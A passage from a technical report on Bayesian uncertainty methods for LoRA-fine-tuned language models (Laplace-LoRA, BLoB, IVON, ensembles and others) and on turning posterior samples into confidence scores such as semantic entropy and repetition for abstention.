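Now ask about input 5, far from anything in the training data. The score is $5\times1.39=6.93$, and the point estimate gives a probability of 0.999. But an error in the weight counts five times over here, so the variance of the score is $25\times0.38\approx9.6$. A standard shortcut for averaging over this spread, the probit approximation, shrinks the score before converting it to a probability:

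$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{6.93}{\sqrt{1+\pi\times9.6/8}}\right)\approx\sigma(3.17)\approx0.96$$

With 100 examples instead of ten, and the same fitted probability, the variance of the weight falls to 0.06 and the averaged prediction rises to about 0.996. A system that answers only above 0.98 would therefore abstain with ten examples and answer with 100, whereas it would answer both times if it used the point estimate. At input 1, where the training data are, averaging over the posterior from ten examples only lowers the prediction from 0.80 to 0.78.

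The probit approximation is rough. In the ten-example case, averaging over many draws from the same Gaussian gives about 0.97, so the approximation overcorrects a little.

The simplest version for a network keeps only the diagonal of $F$, one number per weight, and ignores all correlations between weights. Di Sipio applied it to the head of a BERT model fine-tuned with LoRA, and made each prediction by drawing 30 sets of head weights from the Gaussian and averaging the resulting probabilities.

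### Laplace for a whole adapter

Yang and colleagues extended the method to every weight in an adapter and called it Laplace-LoRA. They kept some of the correlations between weights because the diagonal version did not reliably improve calibration. Their approximation, KFAC, drops the correlations between layers and describes the curvature within each layer with two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. In an adapter of rank 8, one matrix is 8 by 8 but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, which would undo LoRA's savings. They therefore store a low-rank version of the larger matrix and build it up batch by batch, without forming the full matrix.

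For prediction, they replace the network near $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ by a straight-line approximation:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x)+J\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

$J$ holds the derivatives of the answer scores with respect to the weights. The scores then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. In the one-weight example, $J$ was 5 and $\Sigma$ was 0.38. One draws scores from this distribution, turns each draw into probabilities and averages the probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that this sampling worked considerably better than the probit approximation, perhaps because the approximation ignores the covariance between different answers' scores.

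Laplace-LoRA is practical because it doesn't require any change to training. It can also set the prior precision from the training data alone, by maximising an estimate of the whole data set's probability, so a team with few labelled examples needn't set any aside for this.

The method takes little extra memory or time during fine-tuning. With Llama 2 7B, collecting the curvature added around 1% to 5% to memory. Ten rounds of collection raised the running time from 8,287 to 8,442 seconds on one data set and from 9,268 to 10,526 on the worst of the six, and real use needs only one round. Answering questions is more demanding, because the derivatives in $J$ require running backwards through the network for each question. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, could not run the method on a 32-billion-weight model because it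 needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor, even with compressed weights and one question at a time.

### Learning the spread during training

Laplace takes the trained weights as given and measures the uncertainty around them afterwards. Variational training learns both together. It picks a simple family of distributions $q$, usually Gaussians, and adjusts $q$ to minimise

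$$\mathcal F=-\mathbb E_{W\sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid W)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(W)\big)$$

The first term measures how badly weights drawn from $q$ fit the training data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Without the second term, training would usually shrink the spread of $q$ towards zero and end at a point estimate. Minimising the sum brings $q$ as close to the true posterior as the family allows, even though the formula doesn't include the true posterior.

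**BLoB.** Wang and colleagues' method gives every entry of the adapter matrix $A$ its own mean and standard deviation, held in matrices $M$ and $\Omega$. Each training step draws a matrix of random noise $\varepsilon$ and sets

$$A=M+\Omega\circ\varepsilon$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. It then runs a batch of questions through $W_0+BA$ and updates $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$ by ordinary backpropagation. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the divergence has a simple form, up to a constant:

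$$\frac{\lVert M\rVert^2+\lVert\Omega\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}-\sum_{ij}\log\Omega_{ij}$$

The logarithm keeps the spread from collapsing, and the squared terms keep it from growing without limit.

The matrix $B$ stays a point estimate. LoRA starts $B$ at zero so that fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. Noise in both matrices would multiply and make the early steps erratic. Using a point estimate for $B$ also halves the additional memory. The noise in $A$ still reaches the full matrix $W$ through $B$, which mixes it, so the entries of $W$ vary together.

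Wang and colleagues argue that a method applied after training can do no better than the weights it starts from, whereas sampling during training can improve the posterior's mean as well as its spread. Their method samples the weights once per training step and about ten times per question at inference. They also give the divergence term an adjustable coefficient, so the width of the posterior depends partly on tuning.

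**ScalaBL.** BLoB's standard deviations add up. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 they come to about 1.6 million numbers, on top of an adapter of 3.8 million. In the 2025 paper, Samplawski and colleagues instead place a short random vector between the two adapter matrices:

$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu+s_\sigma\circ\varepsilon)\,A$$

At rank 8, $s_\mu$ and $s_\sigma$ have eight entries each, so a layer needs 16 extra numbers regardless of its width. The 7-billion-weight model has 57 adapted layers and needs 912 extra numbers, and the 32-billion-weight model needs 2,064. BLoB needs 5.2 million. All the uncertainty in a layer is restricted to eight directions, which limits the distributions the posterior can represent. Predictions take as long as with BLoB because both methods run the whole network once per sample.

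**IVON.** The third variational method replaces the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and works on a full set of weights as well as on an adapter. It gives each weight a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. At every step, IVON draws weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss on a batch, and makes four updates, which Wieczorek and colleagues write as

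$$\begin{aligned}
\hat h&\leftarrow \hat g\,(\theta-m)/v\\
h&\leftarrow \beta_2h+(1-\beta_2)\hat h+\tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2(h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)\\
m&\leftarrow m-\alpha\,(\bar g+\delta m)/(h+\delta)\\
v&\leftarrow 1/\big(\lambda(h+\delta)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line estimates the curvature with little computation. If the loss near its minimum has curvature $c$, the gradient at $\theta$ is $c(\theta-m)$. Multiplying by $(\theta-m)/v$ gives $c(\theta-m)^2/v$, which averages $c$ because $(\theta-m)^2$ averages $v$. The second line keeps a running average $h$ of these noisy estimates, with a correction that stops $h$ from going negative. The third line moves the mean, taking smaller steps where the curvature is high. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\bar g$ is a running average of the gradient. The fourth line sets the variance, which is low where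 the curvature is high, as in the Laplace approximation.

This formula gives the same variance as before for the one-weight example. With $\lambda$ equal to the number of training examples, 10, a prior precision of 1 corresponds to $\delta=0.1$. The average curvature per example is 0.16, so the variance is $1/(10\times0.26)\approx0.38$. In practice the two methods would give slightly different variances, because IVON averages the curvature over its samples and Laplace measures it at the peak.

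*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains that an earlier optimiser of this kind needed a separate curvature calculation for every training example. IVON needs only the ordinary batch gradient. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* and used it to train GPT-2 from scratch with almost the same computing resources as Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam stores a running average of squared gradients for each weight, and IVON stores $h$ instead.

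Using IVON requires control over training, because it has to be the optimiser from the start of a run. The user also has to tune the learning rate and the starting value of $h$, though Wieczorek and colleagues found the two so strongly correlated that they were in effect searching for one number. IVON ignores correlations between weights. At inference, one can use the mean weights alone, which takes a single pass, or draw samples. Wieczorek and colleagues drew 64 samples by default and saw no significant gain from more.

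### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Many teams already have a trained adapter and no wish to train it again. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) turns such an adapter into a distribution by adding as much noise as its performance will tolerate. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) lay out the steps in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark with open-source versions of most of the methods in this section:

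1. Factor $B$ by singular value decomposition into $U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^\top$, and rewrite the adapter as $B'=U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)$ and $A'=V^\top A$. The product is unchanged.
2. Add Gaussian noise to $A'$, with the noise in each row scaled to $\sigma_q/s_i$. Multiplying by $B'$ cancels the $s_i$, so the noise reaches the full weight matrix at the same strength in each of the adapter's directions.
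3. Find the largest $\sigma_q$ that keeps the prediction error on a labelled "anchor" set within a small tolerance of its original value. A binary search does this, with one trial over the anchor set per step.

Only one number, $\sigma_q$, is left to find for the whole model. Samplawski and colleagues searched for it between 0.001 and 0.2 and used the fine-tuning set as the anchor, so they needed no further labels. Halving that range ten times narrows it to a width of about 0.0002.

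The justification for this method is weak. In the Laplace and variational methods, the prior and the data determine the width of the posterior, but in this method the tolerance does, so doubling the tolerance would give a wider "posterior" from the same data. The result is better thought of as a measure of how much disturbance an answer can withstand, which may still be a good guide to when to abstain.

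### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Normally one turns it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same question several times and averages the probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that one can interpret this as a form of variational inference. For a LoRA adapter, a single run computes

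$$W_0x+BA\,\frac{z\circ x}{1-p}$$

where each entry of $z$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Samplawski and colleagues used $p=0.1$ and ten runs in their benchmark. It takes one line of code if the adapter was trained with dropout, but the amount of noise is fixed in advance. Ten thousand training examples leave the distribution of $z$ exactly as wide as ten do. When a scoring rule based on the variance of the samples helped with IVON but not with dropout, Wieczorek and colleagues suspected that the reason was a posterior nobody had actually learned.

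A deep ensemble trains the same adapter several times from different random starting points, then averages the members' probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,\theta_k)$$

$K$ members require $K$ times as much training and storage as one. Storage is the lesser problem because all members share the frozen model. Ten adapters for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 would together contain 38 million numbers, about half a percent of the model's size.

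Each ensemble member is the end point of an optimisation, which finds a peak of the posterior without accounting for how much probability lies around it. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, by Samplawski and colleagues, therefore overstates the case somewhat when it describes ensemble members as, in principle, samples from the true posterior. In the one-weight example there is only one peak, so ten training runs would all end at 1.39 and the ensemble would show no uncertainty, although the posterior variance is 0.38. With large networks, which have many peaks, an ensemble has an advantage over a Gaussian fitted around a single solution, because its members can land on different peaks.

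### Two variants from 2026

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, drop the assumption that the posterior is Gaussian. They control each of the two adapter matrices through a much smaller random matrix. To sample this smaller matrix, they draw from a Gaussian and pass the draw through a normalizing flow, a learned, reversible transformation that can turn the Gaussian into distributions of other shapes. Unlike BLoB, the method makes both $A$ and $B$ uncertain. It adds about 420,000 parameters, and training takes about 1.2 times as much compute. If the random matrices collapse to fixed values and the remaining noise goes to zero, the method reduces to ordinary LoRA.

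Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the adapter's rank as uncertain. Their method, DALorRA, writes the update as $BDA$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that switches each adapter component on or off. This resembles dropout, except that training learns a separate probability for each switch. It adds 520 parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, eight for each of 65 layers. The method treats the switches as independent and does not capture uncertainty about the individual entries of $A$ and $B$.

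### What each answer costs

For most of these methods, the larger computational burden comes after training. Zhang and colleagues timed four of them on Llama 3.1 8B with the small version of Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. Another method, C-LoRA, lets the amount of noise depend on the question.

| Method | Extra parameters | Training time | Time to answer the test set | Memory |
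|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one set of weights | 0 | 1,237 s | 104 s | 7.7 GB |
| BLoB | 2,129,920 | 1,316 s | 1,058 s | 8.2 GB |
| C-LoRA | 578,240 | 4,641 s | 715 s | 11.2 GB |
| DALorRA | 520 | 894 s | 810 s | 9.1 GB |

BLoB adds only 6% to training time but makes answering ten times as slow, because every question goes through the network ten times. Using fewer parameters does little to speed up answering. DALorRA has 4,000 times fewer extra parameters than BLoB and is still nearly eight times as slow as plain LoRA. Zhang and colleagues attribute DALorRA's short training time to sparsity, but it is hard to see how, since the switches take values between 0 and 1 during training and the frozen model does most of the arithmetic either way. Differences in the code may explain some of the time saved.

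Samplawski and colleagues found the same pattern in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, which measured latency and peak memory on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The methods that draw ten samples were all much slower than a single adapter, and none was significantly faster than the others. Nearly all methods needed the same peak memory as a single adapter, because the samples run one after another. Laplace-LoRA was the exception, using an extreme amount of memory that grew steeply with model size. It was also slower than a single adapter, even though it doesn't run the network once per sample.

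Running the samples side by side would save time but use more memory. Long answers add to the computation, since ten sampled adapters that each write a 200-token reply produce 2,000 tokens for one question. Answering with the mean of the posterior avoids the repeated passes and takes the same amount of computation as ordinary LoRA, but in Wang and colleagues' tests of BLoB it gave up some of the gain in calibration. Another way to avoid them is to confine the uncertainty to the head. The frozen network then runs only as often as it would without a Bayesian method, and drawing hundreds of samples of a small head adds almost no computation.

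### Choosing a method

All of these methods need access to the model's weights, so a team that can reach a model only through a text interface can't use them. A team that already has a finished adapter must choose mostly between Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA, and for a large model the first is the better choice because it needs less memory. A team that has yet to fine-tune can use BLoB or ScalaBL, which add little overhead to training. IVON makes sense for a team that is going to train all the weights anyway.

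In their 2026 benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues found that the advantage of Bayesian methods over point estimates faded as the training set grew. They advise trying temperature scaling first if a team has spare labelled examples and mainly wants calibrated probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a single fitted number and needs only one pass per question.

| Method | Labelled data needed after ordinary training | Memory | Forward passes per question | Access to training |
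|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a head | The head's whole training set, at every step | Small: stored samples of the head | As many as without it | Head only |
| Laplace on a head | The training set, once more | Small | As many as without it | None, but needs gradients |
| Laplace-LoRA | The training set, once more; no validation set | Low in training, very high when answering | One, plus backward passes | None, but needs gradients |
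| BLoB | None | About 40% to 50% more adapter parameters | About 10, or 1 with the mean | Full control of fine-tuning |
| ScalaBL | None | About 1,000 to 2,000 extra parameters | About 10 | Full control of fine-tuning |
| IVON | None | About the same as Adam | 1 with the mean, up to 64 with samples | Must replace the optimiser |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | An anchor set, which can be the fine-tuning set | Same as LoRA | About 10 | None |
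| Dropout at test time | None | Same as LoRA | About 10 | Adapter trained with dropout |
| Ensemble | None | One adapter per member | One per member, usually 3 to 10 | Several complete runs |
| Bayesian-LoRA | None | About 420,000 extra parameters | One per sample | Full control of fine-tuning |
| DALorRA | None | About 20% more than LoRA | About 10, or 1 with the mean | Full control of fine-tuning |

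## Turning posterior samples into a confidence score

Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives its own answer probabilities, but applying a threshold requires one number per question. For multiple choice, simple arithmetic on the sampled probabilities gives that number. For free text, the system first has to work out which replies give the same answer.

### Four scores for multiple choice

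Suppose a system draws $S$ settings of the weights, and setting $s$ gives option $k$ the probability $p_k^{(s)}$. The average over settings,

$$\bar p_k=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_k^{(s)},$$

is the sampled version of the posterior predictive. The simplest score is the highest of these averages, which is MaxProb applied to averaged probabilities. Predictive entropy uses the averages of all the options:

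$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k\bar p_k\ln\bar p_k$$

It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option is equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the entropy that the individual settings have on average:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\big(p^{(s)}\big)$$

Mutual information is how much we would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which setting of the weights is right. It is zero if all the settings agree. Entropy and mutual information measure uncertainty, so a system that uses them abstains when they are high.

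Wieczorek and colleagues proposed the fourth score, the averaged probability of the top option minus its standard deviation across the samples:

$$g=\bar p_\kappa-\sigma_\kappa,\qquad \sigma_\kappa^2=\frac1{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(p_\kappa^{(s)}-\bar p_\kappa\big)^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the option with the highest average. The penalty changes only the confidence and never the answer.

Two yes-or-no questions, with made-up probabilities, show how the scores differ. The first is "Is it sunny in Lisbon today?", asked of a model without access to weather reports. The second is "Did the railway reach Tartu before 1880?"

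| | Lisbon | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" in four samples | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.70 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.50, 0.36 |
| Highest averaged probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0005 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Both questions have the same highest average and the same predictive entropy, but the other two scores differ sharply between them.

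With only two options, predictive entropy always ranks questions in the same order as the highest average probability. With more options, the two rankings can differ. Suppose one question's average probabilities are 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and another's are 0.60, 0.40 and almost nothing for the rest. Their entropies are 1.05 and 0.67, so the second question looks safer by entropy, although its top answer is more likely to be wrong. Wieczorek and colleagues found that MaxProb consistently beat predictive entropy for selective prediction.

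Mutual information is a poor score on its own, because it is also zero when every setting gives two answers the same even odds. It is more useful for deciding what to do after abstaining. A high value, as for Tartu, suggests looking the answer up or passing the question to someone who knows. High entropy with low mutual information, as for Lisbon, suggests that more training text wouldn't help.

### Should disagreement count against an answer?

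If the posterior is correct and every error is equally harmful, the disagreement between samples should not make us trust the Tartu answer less.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and abstaining scores 0. A setting that gives the answer probability $p$ has an expected score of $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$. The average over settings is then $3\bar p-2$, which depends only on the average probability. For Tartu, the four settings give expected scores of 0.97, 0.85, −0.50 and −0.92, which average 0.10. The average for Lisbon is also 0.10. Since both averages are above 0, the system should answer both questions. If the penalty for wrong answers were large enough to make the averages negative, it should abstain on both.

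*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the general form of this argument. Once we choose a loss, meaning a rule for how heavily to penalise each mistake, the smallest achievable expected loss is a measure of uncertainty. This measure is the variance for squared error and the entropy for a logarithmic penalty on the stated probabilities. By the same reasoning, a system whose answers are scored only as right or wrong should use one minus the highest averaged probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) treats this as a limitation, because epistemic uncertainty cannot be "priced in" to loss minimisation even though a decision-maker might benefit from knowing about it.

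Wieczorek and colleagues defend their penalty in two ways, and neither fully answers this argument. One is risk aversion, the preference for a sure gain over a gamble with the same average. But a single answer to either question is the same gamble, with a 70% chance of being right. Risk aversion matters only when many answers depend on the same weights. A hundred questions like the one about Lisbon, each depending on separate weather, would produce around 30 errors. A hundred questions about Estonian railways, all with the Tartu probabilities, would produce about 1, 5, 50 or 64, depending on which setting of the weights is right. An operator who could tolerate 30 errors but not 64 has a reason to penalise spread, because the harm from each error then depends on how many others there are.

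Their other defence treats the score as a cautious lower bound. If the sampled probabilities follow a Gaussian, there is about an 84% chance that the true probability lies above the mean minus one standard deviation. The Gaussian assumption is rough for Tartu, where the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. And the expected score depends on the average probability, not on a lower bound.

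The better reason for a penalty is that the posterior is itself an approximation. If the fourth setting should have had twice the weight of each of the others, the Tartu average falls to 0.63 and the expected score becomes negative, but the Lisbon average stays at 0.70. When the samples disagree, the average depends heavily on how they are weighted. This sensitivity doesn't prove that the answer deserves less confidence, since doubling the weight of the first setting instead would raise the Tartu average to 0.76. It does justify caution if we suspect that the averages are too extreme. We have some reason to suspect this when the posterior covers only an adapter, because it leaves out all uncertainty about the model's frozen weights.

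Sampling noise also accounts for part of the spread. The standard error of the Tartu average is 0.16 with four samples and would be 0.04 with the 64 that Wieczorek and colleagues used. Drawing more samples reduces this noise but does not correct an error in the posterior.

The size of the penalty has only an empirical justification. Wieczorek and colleagues subtract one standard deviation because this worked better than subtracting the variance, and the standard deviation depends on how wide the chosen method makes the posterior. The score therefore has to be tested, and they found that it helped mainly when the system was allowed very few errors. The penalised score is also no longer a probability and is systematically underconfident, so they use the plain average when they measure calibration.

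One of their examples shows how large the penalty can be. A model had to judge whether either of two photographs contained a green bookshelf with seven full shelves. With ordinary training, it wrongly said that one did, with 0.995 confidence. The variationally trained model made the same mistake, but the penalty lowered its confidence from 0.69 to 0.33, and it abstained. They picked the example to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often such successes occur.

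### Free text and semantic entropy

None of these scores applies directly to free text, where the options aren't listed and one answer has many wordings. The entropy over strings can be high merely because a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* that the probability computed for a reply may not match how often the system would produce it, because systems usually adjust the model's probabilities when they generate text, for example by ignoring unlikely tokens. Sampling replies and comparing them avoids this problem, because the sample already reflects the adjustments.

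The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy, an entropy over meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into the version that later work builds on:

1. Sample several replies to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group replies that mean the same. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment.
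3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, replaces the probabilities in step 3 with counts, so it works on models that return only text. Suppose we ask "In what year did the railway reach Tartu?" and six replies amount to 1876, three to 1877 and one to 1889. The discrete semantic entropy is

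$$-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.90$$

The entropy would have been zero if all ten replies had meant 1876, however they were worded, and $\ln10\approx2.30$ if each had meant something different. The maximum depends on the number of replies, and the unit depends on the base of the logarithm. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses five replies and base-2 logarithms, so its scores run from 0 to 2.32 bits. A threshold chosen for one setup will be wrong for another.

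Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different data set than its training questions. The models are old now, but the reason for grouping replies by meaning doesn't depend on them.

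The advantage is smaller in some other tests. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compares semantic entropy with the log-probability of a single reply. With the chat version of Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the ROC AUC was 0.85 for semantic entropy and 0.80 for the single reply. With the base model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, semantic entropy scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This comparison may understate how well the method works. Tomani and colleagues give every meaning equal weight, whereas Farquhar and colleagues weight each meaning by its probability. OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the method, reports in a blog post that changing its own earlier formula in a similar way gave much better results.

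The grouping step can split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that differ. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service replied once with "1998" and twice with "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different answers, so the question came out as uncertain. In another case that OATML describes, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same, though the question was which of them encephalitis inflames. Wrongly splitting answers causes a needless abstention, but wrongly merging them can hide a real disagreement, which is worse for a system meant to catch errors.

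Long answers need another step, because two paragraphs about the same person may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the entropy over those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. Scoring each claim lets a system withhold a doubtful one and keep the rest of the paragraph, but it requires many more calls to the model.

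OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering alone, even for short answers. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, where another random seed would have produced a different answer.

### Estimating entropy from a few replies

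Ten replies may not include every answer a model could give, in which case the entropy computed from them is too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this by comparing discrete semantic entropy from ten replies with semantic entropy from a hundred.

Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If $n$ replies contain $k$ meanings and $f_1$ of those appear once, the estimated total number of meanings is

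$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

In the Tartu example this is $3\times10/9\approx3.3$, slightly more than the three we saw. The formula fails when every reply is different, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with an estimate based on how similar the replies are. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the combination cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 1.79 to 0.69 for one of their five models. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another estimator for the same problem.

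A more accurate entropy estimate isn't always a better confidence score, because an underestimate that left the ranking of questions unchanged wouldn't affect abstention. McCabe and colleagues also found that the estimated number of meanings alone predicted wrong answers at least as well as many scores that were more complex.

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) treat the probabilities of the different meanings as unknown and use Bayesian inference, starting from a prior and updating it with each reply. Suppose there are two possible meanings, the prior is uniform over the ways to divide the probability between them, and the first two replies agree. Discrete semantic entropy is zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty. The Bayesian estimate of the entropy is 0.46, out of a maximum of $\ln2\approx0.69$, because two replies are little evidence.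 After ten replies that all agree, it falls to 0.25.

The full method also uses the probability of each reply. If the string "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, the meaning Paris has a probability of at least 0.9, so even one reply can show that the entropy is low. The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate it from 200 other questions. They keep sampling until the variance of the entropy estimate is small enough, so hard questions get more replies than easy ones. On average, the method needed 59% as many replies as the approach of Farquhar and colleagues to detect errors equally well. With just two replies per question, it raised the ROC AUC for Llama 2 on TriviaQA from 0.67 to 0.74.

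The posterior here describes the replies of one fixed model. With enough replies, we can estimate almost exactly how often that model would answer 1876, but we learn nothing about whether models with other plausible weights would give the same answer.

### Repetition and ambiguous questions

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question as a whole, but a system has to decide whether to give a particular answer. Cole and colleagues score that answer directly. They generate it by taking the most probable token at each step, then sample ten more answers. The repetition score is the share of samples that match the original answer exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For the Tartu question, the score is 0.6 if the model's answer is 1876 and 0.1 if it is 1889, although the semantic entropy is the same. A second score, diversity, is calculated by dividing the number of distinct sampled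 answers by the number of samples and subtracting the result from one, which gives 0.7 for these samples.

Their main interest was in ambiguous questions, such as "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" They prompted Google's PaLM to write out one interpretation before answering, for example by naming *Fallout 76*. The samples then vary in both interpretation and answer, and the repetition score reflects both kinds of uncertainty:

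$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_d P(a\mid d)\,P(d\mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is an interpretation of it, and $a$ is an answer. An answer that is right under several interpretations gets probability from all of them.

| ROC AUC | Probability of the answer | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, unambiguous only | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous questions included | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 |

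On clear questions, the model's own probability did slightly better than repetition and needed no extra samples. On AmbigQA, repetition did much better, letting the system answer 26% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for the probability. With an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, the figures were 53% and 27%. Part of this gap may arise because the interpretations are sometimes long, which makes their probabilities harder to compare. Five samples gave most of the benefit of ten, with a ROC AUC of 0.801.

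Repetition doesn't show why the samples differ. Cole and colleagues tried to predict from the samples whether a question was ambiguous, and their best method was right 58% of the time, while always guessing "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time. A low repetition score is therefore a reason for a system to abstain, but the samples give little indication of whether it should ask the user what they meant.

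Repetition also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and Cole and colleagues at 0.5. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16. This raises the repetition score even though the model itself is unchanged.

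### Sampling text or sampling weights

As originally tested, semantic entropy and repetition are not Bayesian in this report's sense. Farquhar and colleagues sampled every reply from a single model and varied only the random seed. Tomani and colleagues did the same, but noted that earlier work had sampled from an ensemble of models.

Sampling from one model can miss disagreement between plausible settings, as the yes-or-no Tartu question shows. If ordinary training had ended at the setting that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, there would be about a 90% chance that ten replies were all "yes". In that case the semantic entropy would be zero, even though other plausible settings lean towards "no".

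If a system with a posterior draws a new setting of the weights for each reply, on average seven in ten replies about Tartu will be "yes", which matches the posterior predictive. The split would be the same for Lisbon, so one reply per setting measures the total uncertainty but not where it comes from. To separate the two cases, the system needs several replies from each setting. With four settings and ten replies each, every Lisbon group would contain about 7 "yes" replies, while the four Tartu groups would contain about 10, 9 or 10, 5, and 3 or 4. The entropy of all 40 replies minus the average entropy within the groups estimates the mutual information. Farquhar and colleagues mention mutual information as an alternative to entropy but do not test it.

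This estimate requires 40 replies, and it is also biased. An entropy estimated from ten replies tends to fall further below the true value than one estimated from 40, so the difference tends to be too high, and settings that agree perfectly will seem to disagree slightly. Sampling more replies per setting or applying a correction like those above can fix this.

### Choosing the reply that agrees best with the others

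Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the sampled replies to choose an answer as well as to score it. It comes from machine translation, where the most probable sentence is often a bad translation. The system generates many replies and picks the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y'}\sum_{y}u(y,y')$$

The utility $u$ measures how similar two replies are. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), Daheim, Meister and colleagues extend minimum Bayes risk decoding to a posterior over the weights by pooling replies from several sampled sets of weights. They use the chosen reply's total similarity to the pooled replies as a confidence score. Another version sums the similarities between all pairs of replies.

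If $u$ is 1 when two replies have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the method picks the most common answer, and that answer's average utility is its share of the replies. For the year of the Tartu railway, the method picks 1876, with a share of 0.6. When the replies come from many sampled settings, this share estimates the highest averaged probability, so the method extends that score, the simplest one for multiple-choice questions, to free text.

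A graded utility gives partial credit, which would help when the sampled answers include both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but it could also hide errors. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. These answers differ by one letter, so a measure of overall textual similarity might count them as near agreement. For factual questions, a strict comparison of meaning looks safer.

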